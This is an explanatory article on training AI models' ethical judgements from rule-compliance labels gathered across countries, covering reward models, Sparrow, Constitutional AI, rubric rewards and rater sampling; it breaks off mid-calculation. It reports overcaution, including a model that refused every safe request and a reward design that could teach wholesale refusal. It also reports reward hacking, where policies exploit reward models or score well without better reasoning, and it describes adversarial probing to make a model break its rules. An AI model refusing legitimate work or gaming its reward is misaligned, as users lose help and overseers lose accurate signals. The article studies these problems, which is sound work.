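# Reinforcement learning from diverse global feedback for an AI's ethical judgements

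## What the proposal is and how learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where nobody can write a program that measures success, as with politeness or good advice. Reinforcement learning from diverse global feedback would apply the method to an AI's ethical judgements. Raters in many countries and cultures judge whether each of the AI's replies complies with short, plain-language rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A second model learns to predict the raters' verdicts, and the AI then learns by trial and error to give replies that the second model scores highly. The developer keeps collecting new verdicts. The aim is to keep the AI in line with human values, which differ from place to place and change over time.

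The proposal addresses a weakness of written rules, which is that people have to interpret a rule like "do not be disrespectful" before they can apply it. Careful drafting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives an example from the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave: "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." People can interpret that sentence in many ways, which leads them to rank the same replies differently. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw on the sociology of knowledge to argue that people's social position shapes how they interpret the world, so a narrow group of raters may produce a model geared to that group's expectations. Interpretations also change over time, even when the wording of a rule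 stays the same. For example, a remark that most people heard as affectionate teasing thirty years ago can strike their children as an insult.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that in ethics the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, and that intelligence alone does not settle the trade-offs. This is a reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the right reading by itself. OpenAI grants that the objection has some force in mathematics, where success has an objective test. The argument about ethics seems right but only partly supports the proposal. A capable model may well predict how people in a given region would take a remark, but that does not settle whose reading should prevail. OpenAI concludes that developers still need explicit, public rules; the proposal is that a wide range of people should also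 judge how the rules apply.

### A joke in three regions

Raters in different regions can disagree about whether the same response breaks a rule. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an AI for a joke about religious fasting, and the AI tells one about a man who keeps the fast very strictly between meals. The AI is supposed to follow the rule "Do not be disrespectful about religion", and a hundred raters in each of three regions judge whether the joke broke it. In Region 1, where people tease each other about their own customs, 10 raters say it did. In Region 2, 40 say so. In Region 3, where people take the fast seriously and think a machine has no right to joke about it, 85 say so.

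All 300 raters read the same words under the same rule, and they could disagree without any of them being careless. Pooling their verdicts gives a violation rate of 45%, which describes Region 1 and Region 3 badly. Simple pooling is one example of an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many raters' conflicting judgements into one training signal. Weighting the three regions differently would give other figures.

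### The training loop

RLHF for language models starts from a model that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers usually then train it on example answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why they do not stop there. Good examples cost a lot, a fixed set of them does not adapt when preferences change, and qualities like tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. People also find it easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. So the developer runs a loop:

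1. The developer gives prompts to the current AI, which the field calls the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing replies, and samples several replies to each prompt.
2. Raters judge the replies. They may pick the better of two, rank several, attach a label to each, or explain in words what is wrong.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these judgements. A reward model is any model that turns a reply into a score.
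4. The policy trains against the reward model. It produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more probable.
5. The developer samples fresh replies from the improved policy and goes round again.

Step 4 uses a reward model because it needs far more scores than people could supply by hand. The policy therefore trains only on an estimate of the raters' judgements, and it will reproduce any errors that estimate makes about Region 3.

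For judgements of the "this one is better" kind, the usual way to fit the reward model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each reply a score *r* and ties the scores to choices by a formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

Let A be the fasting joke, with a score of 2, and let B be a tamer joke about the AI's own inability to eat, with a score of 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so a rater should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5. Adding 50 to both scores wouldn't change the result, because the formula uses only the difference between them, so a score has no meaning by itself. In fitting, the developer starts with the raters' choices, and the training procedure looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73% of raters picked A, the fitted gap would be about 1.

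As Liu and colleagues point out, this standard model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. Suppose that 95 of the 100 raters in Region 1 preferred the fasting joke, 80 in Region 2 and 44 in Region 3. The total is 219 out of 300, or 73%, so the fitted gap is again 1. Three hundred people who all leaned mildly towards A would have produced the same number, so it doesn't show that most raters in Region 3 preferred the tamer joke. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that merging people's judgements can be useful when a system must choose one action, but they object to treating the result as a representation of those people. They ask anyone who claims to represent human disagreement to state whose preferences define success.

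Step 4 needs a brake. A policy that pursues score without limit will tend to find replies that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the policy maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its replies have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the two jokes were the only possible replies and the starting model told them equally often. With τ = 1, the trained policy tells the fasting joke 73% of the time, the same as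 the share of raters who preferred it. With τ = 0.25, it tells that joke 98% of the time. The penalty guards against exploitation of the reward model, and in this example weakening it also makes the policy tell the minority's preferred joke less often. The penalty does not correct errors in the reward model's estimates of raters' preferences, and it keeps the policy close to whatever leanings the starting model had.

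Repeating the loop would let the AI follow changing values, though much depends on what the developer does with old verdicts. For Sparrow, a dialogue agent built in 2022, DeepMind added new data to the existing training set. Old verdicts therefore still count. If 45% of 900 earlier verdicts found a violation and 65% of 300 recent ones did, the merged figure is 50%, and the reward model lags behind current opinion. A developer can discard the older verdicts or give them less weight, but that leaves less data to learn from.

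### Preferences and compliance labels

The formula above uses preferences, such as "I like this reply better." The proposal relies mainly on a different judgement, the compliance label, which is one rater's verdict on whether a reply or dialogue followed a given rule, such as "This reply broke the rule." A rater can prefer a reply that they say broke the rule. In Region 3, 85 out of 100 raters said that the fasting joke broke the rule, and 44 of the same 100 preferred it to the tamer joke, so at least 29 must have done both. Their two judgements are consistent, because they found the joke disrespectful but also funnier.

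A preference between two replies reflects everything a rater cares about, including humour, length, accuracy and manners, and one reply wins even when both are bad. A compliance label records only whether a reply follows a particular rule. A rule-compliance model learns from these labels to predict the probability that a reply follows the rule, so its output can be interpreted without a second reply for comparison. With the raters pooled, that probability would be about 0.55 for the fasting joke.

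Labels are also incomplete, since they cover only what the rules name. In the Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) observe that an agent that always answers "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful, which is why they collected preferences as well as labels. Safety data that people produce without precise guidance can also make a model overcautious or judgemental in tone, according to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

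Raters disagree less when asked about a single rule, but they still disagree, and researchers can measure how much with Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. When Glaese and colleagues had two raters judge each dialogue, alpha was 0.53 for whether it broke any of their specific harm rules and 0.37 for whether it broke a single general rule against harmful statements. Neither figure is high. Alpha also doesn't show why raters disagree. If raters in Region 1 agreed closely with one another about a few hundred jokes, and raters in Region 3 did too, but the two regions disagreed, the pooled alpha could be as low as if the raters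 had not been paying attention.

### Where global feedback can enter

People around the world can influence such a system by writing the rules, judging compliance with them, or weighing them against each other. The proposal as stated has people judge compliance, but much of the power lies in writing and weighing the rules.

Whoever writes the rules decides what raters look for. Drafters from Region 3 might have written "Do not joke about fasts", which would have left the raters little to interpret, and drafters from Region 1 might have written no rule about religion. Glaese and colleagues hoped that rules in plain language would let users and affected groups contribute, but in their study they wrote the rules themselves, consulting domain and legal experts. They also warn that the technique would enforce harmful rules as easily as beneficial ones, so who controls the rules needs separate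 consideration.

Raters who judge compliance with a rule take its wording as given and decide what it means in each case. Here, raters from the three regions judge whether the fasting joke is disrespectful, and their judgements can reflect a change in what people find disrespectful without anyone rewriting the rule.

When rules conflict, the choice of response can depend on how the developer weights them. The user asked for a joke, and a second rule might be "Do what the user asks". If the fasting joke has a probability of 0.95 of following that rule and 0.55 of following the rule about religion, while a polite refusal has 0.30 and 0.99, then adding the two gives the joke the higher score, 1.50 to 1.29. If the developer counts the religion rule double, the refusal scores higher, 2.28 to 2.05, although no rater has changed a verdict. Glaese and colleagues regard this flexibility as a practical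 advantage of collecting data rule by rule, because a developer can alter the weights afterwards without going back to the raters. A developer could therefore ask people all over the world whether responses follow the rules and still decide many of the hard cases alone.

OpenAI's published process uses global opinion indirectly, when the rules are written. For the 2025 study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who ranked four replies to each prompt and scored them against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). OpenAI used the results to draft proposals for rewording the Model Spec, not to train a reward model, and adopted some of the proposals after internal review. It calls the study an early-stage experiment and acknowledges that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. According to the company's 2026 account, anyone at OpenAI can propose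 a change to the Model Spec, staff from across the company approve the final text, and public feedback is one of several sources of revisions.

Other projects cover other parts of the proposal. Sparrow, a research system, was trained on human labels of whether its replies followed rules. *Rule Based Rewards* also turns rules into a training signal, but with AI feedback and only a small amount of human data. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with users of its Claude models in 159 countries and 70 languages, a far wider reach than OpenAI's study had. The interviewer asked about people's hopes and fears for AI, rather than asking them to judge replies. Researchers and companies have tested the parts separately, but none of these projects runs the whole scheme in production, and they don't show what developers do with their raters in private.

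## How a rule-compliance model is trained and used as a reward

DeepMind's Sparrow shows every step from a rater's verdict to a reward. Its designers trained a model to predict people's verdicts on rule compliance, which is the central step of the proposal. Sparrow's underlying language model is now several generations old, and later methods mostly use another AI to apply the rules.

### Collecting the labels

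DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 rules on topics including threats, stereotypes, medical advice and claims to be human. A rater saw one rule and tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it. For "Do not make statements which are threatening", the rater might ask for a villain's speech and then ask the villain to address them by name. The rater then labelled whether Sparrow had followed the rule in the dialogue.

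DeepMind calls this adversarial probing. It produces breaches that are rare in ordinary conversation, and a classifier needs many breaches to learn from. The person who tries to cause a breach also decides whether they succeeded, and some people will judge their own attempts too generously.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* reports that DeepMind collected more than 14,000 conversations. The raters were paid participants working in English. However carefully they labelled, a model trained on their verdicts learns only how people like them read the rules, not how someone would read the same rules in Hausa or Tamil.

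### From labels to a probability

DeepMind then fine-tuned a language model as a classifier. Its input was the dialogue, the text of one rule and the question "Did Sparrow follow the rule?", and it learned to predict the rater's answer, Yes or No. The probability it gave to Yes was the score for that rule. Because the rule's wording was part of the input, one classifier could handle all 23 rules. A developer could also enter a rule that no rater had seen, but the resulting score might not be meaningful.

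Training of this kind usually penalises the classifier by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the rater's answer. Suppose that 100 raters judge the fasting joke and 55 say it followed the rule about religion. If the classifier gives Yes a probability *p* each time, the average penalty is

$$-0.55\log p - 0.45\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.55/*p* = 0.45/(1 − *p*), so the penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.55. With enough data, the classifier's output approaches the share of its own raters who would say Yes.

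As with pooled preferences, that 0.55 does not show how the regions split. A classifier trained on too few jokes to learn anything about them could also produce it. Separate predictions for each region would show the split, if the developer had enough labels from each.

Raters agreed more about specific harm rules than about one general rule against harm, and the specific rules also produced a better classifier. Glaese and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind of label and compared them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dialogue that followed the rule than to a randomly chosen one that broke it, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Specific rules gave an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the general rule. With half the data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.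 Specific labels therefore did better at half the quantity than general labels did at full quantity, which would save money for anyone paying raters in dozens of countries.

However, AUC measures only how well the classifier orders the dialogues. A classifier that gave every compliant dialogue 0.52 and every breach 0.51 would have a perfect AUC, but adding its scores to another reward would make almost no difference.

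### Adding the rule scores to the preference score

Adding is what DeepMind did with them. For reinforcement learning it averaged the rule scores, normalised the result and combined it with the score from a preference model. In outline:

$$\text{reward} = N(r_{\text{pref}}) + N\!\left(\frac{1}{23}\sum_{i=1}^{23} p_i\right)$$

Here *r*_pref is the preference score, *p_i* is the predicted probability that the reply follows rule *i*, and *N* is normalisation, which puts the two quantities on a comparable scale, commonly by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, a preference score that ranges over several units would outweigh an average that always lies between 0 and 1.

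DeepMind also used the scores in a way that involved no further training. Sparrow generated several candidate replies, and the system chose the one with the highest reranking score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{\bar R}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{23} p_i\right)^{1/23}$$

*R* is the candidate's preference score and *R̄* is an average preference score. The first factor uses the Bradley-Terry formula again to estimate how often raters would prefer this candidate to an average reply. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the 23rd root of the product of all 23 scores.

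### How averaging dilutes a serious breach

A reply that scores 0.98 on 22 rules and 0.10 on the rule against threats very probably contains a threat, but its arithmetic mean is still 0.942. That is only 0.038 below the 0.980 mean of a reply that scores 0.98 on every rule. Even zero, the lowest possible score on the threat rule, would reduce the mean only to 0.937.

| Reply | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
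|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on all 23 rules | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.98 on 22 rules, 0.10 on one | 0.942 | 0.887 |
| 0.94 on 22 rules, 0.98 on one | 0.942 | 0.942 |

The reply in the bottom row probably breaks no rules, but it loses 0.04 on each of 22 rules because of slight doubts about compliance. Its arithmetic mean is therefore the same as that of the threat, which loses 0.88 on a single rule. Normalising the mean afterwards doesn't separate them, because any increase in the threat's penalty applies equally to the harmless reply. The geometric mean does separate them, because one very low score lowers the product more than 22 slight losses do.

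Even the geometric mean gives limited protection. Under the reranking formula, a rule-abiding reply of average appeal scores 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. The threatening reply beats it if its preference score exceeds 0.49/0.887, or about 0.552, so it would win if raters preferred it to an average reply 56 times in 100. Most people dislike threats, so the preference score would usually count against one. The greater risk comes from breaches that people enjoy, such as a good joke at someone else's expense.

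The fasting joke is one of those, and two rounds of averaging dilute Region 3's objection to it. Pooling the regions gives the joke a compliance probability of 0.55. Averaging that with 22 scores of 0.98 gives 0.961, only 0.019 below a blameless reply's score.

Longer lists of rules make the problem worse. With five rules instead of 23, the threat would have pulled the mean down to 0.804. A developer who adds rules to satisfy more communities therefore reduces the penalty for breaking each existing rule, unless the weights change too. One remedy would be to use the lowest rule score instead of the mean, which would give the threat 0.10. But the lowest of 23 imperfect predictions will often be low because of prediction error, and a policy trained on it might learn to refuse many requests.

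### What training achieved

Despite the dilution, the training worked by DeepMind's own measure. When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. According to a DeepMind blog post quoted in SiliconANGLE (2022), the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. Ordinary users would presumably see a rate below 8%, since most of them aren't trying to cause a breach. But the people who judged the result read the same rules in the same language as the people who supplied the training labels, so the figure is weak evidence about how often raters elsewhere would find a breach.

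Glaese and colleagues found more stereotype bias after training than before, although the rules covered stereotypes. A likely reason is that each compliance label covers only one dialogue. Suppose a question mentions a nurse and a surgeon without saying which is a woman, and the agent answers "the nurse". A rater could easily let that pass, since the bias becomes visible only when somebody counts the answers to hundreds of such questions.

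### Replacing the raters with an AI

Within months of Sparrow, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported training a relatively harmless assistant "without any human feedback labels for harms". People supply a short list of principles, the constitution, and an AI applies them. Training has two phases. In the first, a model answers prompts, criticises its own answers and revises them, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the revisions. In the second, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of replies and a model judges which is better. The developer trains a preference model on those judgements and uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

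One motive was speed, since changing the objective means editing the list rather than collecting new human labels. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also cites the time and resources people need to review even a subset of outputs. People still judged the finished assistant. *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and notes that, on harmlessness, crowdworkers' preferences placed this assistant well ahead of one trained on human feedback.

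*Rule Based Rewards* objects that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI much discretion about what counts as harm. Sparrow's raters had the same problem with its single general rule. Anthropic's later paper *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* concludes that a general principle can partly replace a long list of detailed ones, but that detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms.

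OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, from 2024, went back to detailed rules and had an AI check them. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the reply is judgemental.
2. A grader, which is another language model, reads the reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
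3. A simple linear formula turns the probabilities into a score, and the developer adds the score to the ordinary reward from a preference model that measures helpfulness.

The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{pref}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability of a proposition, and each *w* is its weight. OpenAI didn't simply average. It generated about 6,700 sets of four replies, ranked the replies in each set according to its written policy, and fitted the weights so that the total reward would reproduce the ranking. For each pair in which reply *a* should beat reply *b*, the fitting procedure minimises

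$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

If a charming reply that breaks the policy totals 3.0 and a compliant one totals 2.5, the loss is 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when the compliant reply's total is at least 1 higher. Fitting therefore increases the weight on whatever distinguishes the two replies, which counters the dilution in Sparrow's average, at least for the kinds of breach in the fitting data.

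OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 model-generated replies by hand and used the labels to tune the grader's instructions. The procedure needed no other human labels. In a blind evaluation, the model trained this way avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and avoided refusing safe requests in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety data scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. OpenAI combines each pair into an F1 score, an average that is lower when the two numbers are further apart, which gives 97.1 for the first model and 91.7 for the second.

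That comparison somewhat overstates the AI grader's advantage. A third model, trained without safety data, got an F1 of 95.8, higher than the human-data model's score on this test. The human-data model had also been repaired. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal that annotators had marked down. OpenAI had to add more such examples by hand. The experiment is good evidence that human labels are easy to collect badly and slow to fix, but weaker evidence that an AI judges better than people do.

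The evaluators were researchers on the team, experts in the policy, and they measured whether the models followed it, so their results are no evidence about global opinion. *Rule Based Rewards* assumes that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and treats how they should do so as out of scope.

### Rubrics, the current form

In research from 2025 and 2026, AI judges commonly work from a rubric written for each prompt. Reinforcement learning had worked well on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and developers wanted something similar for questions no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medicine and science. Their best version beat the usual alternative, in which an AI judge gives a reply one overall mark, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical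 test, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describes developers using rubrics both alongside automatic checks and in place of them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard way to calculate the reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. An AI verifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each criterion holds. The reply earns points equal to the size of the weight for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. The reward is the points earned divided by the total available.

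A rubric for a joke about religious fasting might give "is funny" and "is about fasting" a weight of 5 each, and "mocks people who fast" a weight of −3. If the verifier decides that the fasting joke is mocking, the joke still earns 10 of 13 points for being funny and on topic, a score of 0.77. If the verifier decides that the tamer joke about the AI's inability to eat isn't about fasting, that joke earns 5 points for being funny and 3 for not mocking anyone, a score of 0.62. The joke that broke the rule again scores higher, and only changing the weights would prevent this.

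The verifier's yes-or-no verdict also discards information about disagreement that Sparrow's classifier kept. A compliance probability of 0.55 at least indicates that many raters objected. A yes-or-no verdict on "mocks people who fast" gives the policy the same reward whether 5% or 45% of people would disagree with the verdict. OpenAI's grader does produce probabilities, but they are the probabilities one language model assigns to "yes", which need not match the share of people who would say "yes".

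### Cost, consistency and whose reading counts

AI judges are cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on about 320 prompts, with seven or so criteria each, in which the judge cost about $12 for five passes through the data. Even if the judge marked only one reply per prompt on each pass, it gave about 12,000 verdicts at a tenth of a cent each. A person who took 20 seconds over each verdict would need about 67 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the human work needed, since a reward model spares people from marking every reply, but the gap is large enough to explain why developers switched to AI judges.

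Consistency is harder to assess. A single AI judge can apply the same instructions to every reply, and a correction to them takes effect everywhere at once. Human annotators need audits and retraining, and they bring habits that nobody asked for. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A single instruction to the grader could fix that, if somebody noticed the problem.

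Different AI judges still apply the same criterion differently. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics reduced but didn't remove the variation in performance between judges of different sizes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and found that changing the judge meaningfully affected the trained policy. In OpenAI's tests, graders' average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Choosing a judge is therefore partly choosing how to interpret the rules, and at present the developer makes that choice. Some evaluators pool the verdicts of several AI judges, which can reduce the bias of any one of them. But a panel of models isn't a sample of the world's people, and models trained on similar text may well share blind spots.

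The one study here that applied AI feedback directly to ethical judgement had poor results. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues trained small models on scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with human answers. On questions about virtue, ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised accuracy from 55% to 79%, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback brought it back to about 56%. They blame a policy model too weak to learn from the reward, and suspect that it found ways to score well without reasoning better. Because the models were small, this is a poor guide to what a current system would do. The results for their reward models are also weaker than they look. The 94% reported for questions about justice is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer labelled as worse. The paper counts this as success because those answers were more detailed, but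 the figure may reflect how detailed the answers were rather than good ethical judgement.

The proposal's main loss from using an AI judge is that the judge can't pick up a change in people's values unless someone tells it about the change. If people in Region 1 came to find jokes about fasting hurtful, new raters there would start labelling them as breaches, and a model retrained on those labels would do the same. An AI judge with the same rule and instructions would keep giving its old verdict. *Rule Based Rewards* acknowledges that moving feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases, and it suggests using human data alongside the AI's.

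A developer could do that with far fewer labels than full human feedback requires, by having people in each country label a small set of replies and testing the AI judge against every set. If people in each of the 19 countries in OpenAI's 2025 study labelled 518 replies, as OpenAI's researchers did, the total would be about 9,800 labels, fewer than the number of conversations DeepMind collected for Sparrow. But the developer couldn't tell from one label per reply how opinion varies within a country, and using ten raters per reply would bring the total to about 98,000. Labels from different countries would also conflict on replies like the fasting joke. The developer would then have to tune a separate judge for each country or decide which country's labels the judge should match.

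## Recruiting raters across countries and reading their disagreement

Labels from two countries can conflict because people there have different values, or because of how the developer collected them. For example, most of the raters in one country may have been students, or a joke about fasting may have lost its meaning in translation. The developer needs to rule out explanations like these before treating the labels as evidence of what people in each country think.

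### The main collections

Researchers have collected judgements across many countries, but none of the largest collections includes the proposal's exact question, whether an AI's reply broke a stated rule.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models. The participants chose the subjects and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports how offensive people in eight world regions found comments from social media. A companion study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), compares the ratings with the raters' answers to a questionnaire about their moral values.

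*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions about self-driving car dilemmas, collected in ten languages through the Moral Machine website. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which of four AI replies they preferred, and compared their choices with what 21 models wrote. They then hired other people in the same countries to produce a training dataset called Community Alignment.

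| Collection | People | Where | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | born in 75 countries | 1 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 countries | at least 3 in each region |
| Moral Machine | millions | 233 countries and territories | not fixed |
| Five-country survey | about 15,000 | 5 countries | about 5,000 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | the same 5 countries | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

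### Who gets asked

A sampling frame is the list of people from whom a researcher draws a sample. To study what a country thinks, the list would ideally contain every adult there, but it usually contains only people with accounts on a survey or labelling site. PRISM used Prolific, whose workers outside the UK and US come mostly from Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share of the sample. Their sample still leans white, Western and educated, because regional quotas don't control who is recruited within each region.

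Davani's team also set quotas for age and gender. It required at least 15% of the raters in each region to be 50 or older, since older people use such sites less. It still found only 43 raters in South Korea and 57 in Qatar, and it stopped collecting data in Eastern Europe because of the war in Ukraine. About two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, a higher share than in any other country. Chinese raters also gave the lowest offensiveness scores, and the team acknowledges that this may reflect the particular pool of raters rather than the country.

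People who join online studies may also think differently about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) funded ten teams to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Some teams found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide between people with good internet access and people without it.

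Recruiting more raters from the same site won't fix this. Suppose 85% of all adults in Region 3 would say the fasting joke broke the rule. Among the 40% who use survey sites the figure is 70%, and among everyone else it is 95%. A developer who recruits online will get an answer near 70%, and adding ten thousand raters would only make the developer more confident in that wrong number.

For the five-country survey, the polling company YouGov matched its samples to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. This corrects for those traits, but people who share all four can still differ in how religious they are or how much they like AI, and some may be far more likely than others to take surveys.

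The Moral Machine had no sampling frame, since its respondents were whoever visited the website. MIT News reported that responses came from 233 countries and territories, but only 130 of these supplied 100 or more. A follow-up on the same website, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three of its dilemmas.

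The choice of raters can change which model is preferred. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from PRISM's US sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how everyone else had rated that model. When only men chose, the population as a whole tended to do worse than when a representative group of the same size chose. When only white people chose, average satisfaction across the population looked slightly better, but non-white people were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

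### Language and prompts

PRISM was almost entirely in English, and D3CODE was entirely in English. D3CODE also required raters to report a high level of fluency. In many countries, fluent English speakers tend to have more schooling and more foreign contacts, so a fluency filter can exclude the people whose judgements differ most from the developer's.

Translation lets more people take part, but it can change the question. For the rule "Do not be disrespectful about religion", one translator might choose a word closer to "rude" and another a word closer to "blasphemous", so raters in the two countries would be applying different rules. A developer can look for such shifts by asking a second translator to turn the text back into English, or by showing both versions to bilingual raters.

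Translated replies may also differ from what users would receive. Zhang and colleagues had professionals translate one set of replies into each language, but when models answered directly in Hindi, some gave more traditional answers than they had in English. Using speech would help people who don't read easily, but one of the OpenAI grant teams found that poor speech recognition made it hard to transcribe discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major languages of the Philippines.

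Developers also have to decide who chooses the prompts. PRISM's participants chose their own, which showed what mattered to them. People in the US asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else. But letting participants choose makes ratings hard to compare, since a model can rank higher in one country just because people there asked about things it handles well. In PRISM, one model did well on controversial subjects and poorly on ordinary requests, and another did the reverse.

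When all raters judge the same fixed prompts, whoever selects the prompts decides what raters can object to. About half of D3CODE's 4,554 comments came from a pool on which earlier raters had disagreed, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. All came from existing English-language datasets, which Davani and colleagues warn probably contain little about the politics, celebrations and social groups of particular regions. An Indian rater can't register offence at an insult about caste if the set has none. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in Malaysia, instead generated its prompts from topics that recurred in about 690,000 remarks from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts.

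### What the candidate replies leave out

Even with the right people and prompts, raters can only judge the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the AI to mention their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater and an atheist will each choose the warmest or best-written one, and they may choose the same reply.

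The Bradley-Terry formula shows why no amount of such data would help. Suppose a rater scores a reply as

$$r = q + w\,v$$

where *q* is how well written the reply is, *v* is how religious it is, and *w* is how much this rater wants religious comfort. The formula uses only the difference between two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = (q_A - q_B) + w\,(v_A - v_B)$$

If both replies are equally secular, then *v_A* = *v_B* and the term containing *w* disappears. A devout rater and an atheist then have the same probability of choosing A, whatever their values of *w*, so no number of these comparisons would reveal how the two raters differ.

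This problem affects compliance labels slightly less, because a rater in Region 3 who sees four jokes about fasting can say that all four broke the rule. But the developer still doesn't learn whether that rater would accept a gentler joke or reject any joke about religion.

This problem is common in practice. Zhang and colleagues used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. In all five countries, people's preferences were spread widely over both scales. The 21 models, answering in English, almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies, and their range covered only 41% of the human preference scores. Four replies sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional reply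 only 15% of the time and a survival reply 30% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then asked one model to write all four candidates together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The two figures rose to 60% and 53%. When they fine-tuned models towards a chosen set of values using ordinary candidates, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, even with PRISM's replies, which came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied candidates, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

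An AI judge made the choices in that training experiment and scored the results, so the win rates don't show that people would have been happier. They do support the narrower claim that a value has to vary among the candidate replies before training can learn it. For the fasting joke, a developer would want the set to include a joke that believers tell each other, a joke about a neutral subject, and a polite refusal. Local people may need to write some of these, since a model's idea of a traditional reply could be a caricature.

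### How many raters

Suppose that 70% of people in one country and 50% in another would say that a reply broke the rule. The real difference is 0.20. With *n* randomly chosen raters in each country, the standard error of the measured difference, which is roughly how far it typically lands from the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46}{n}}$$

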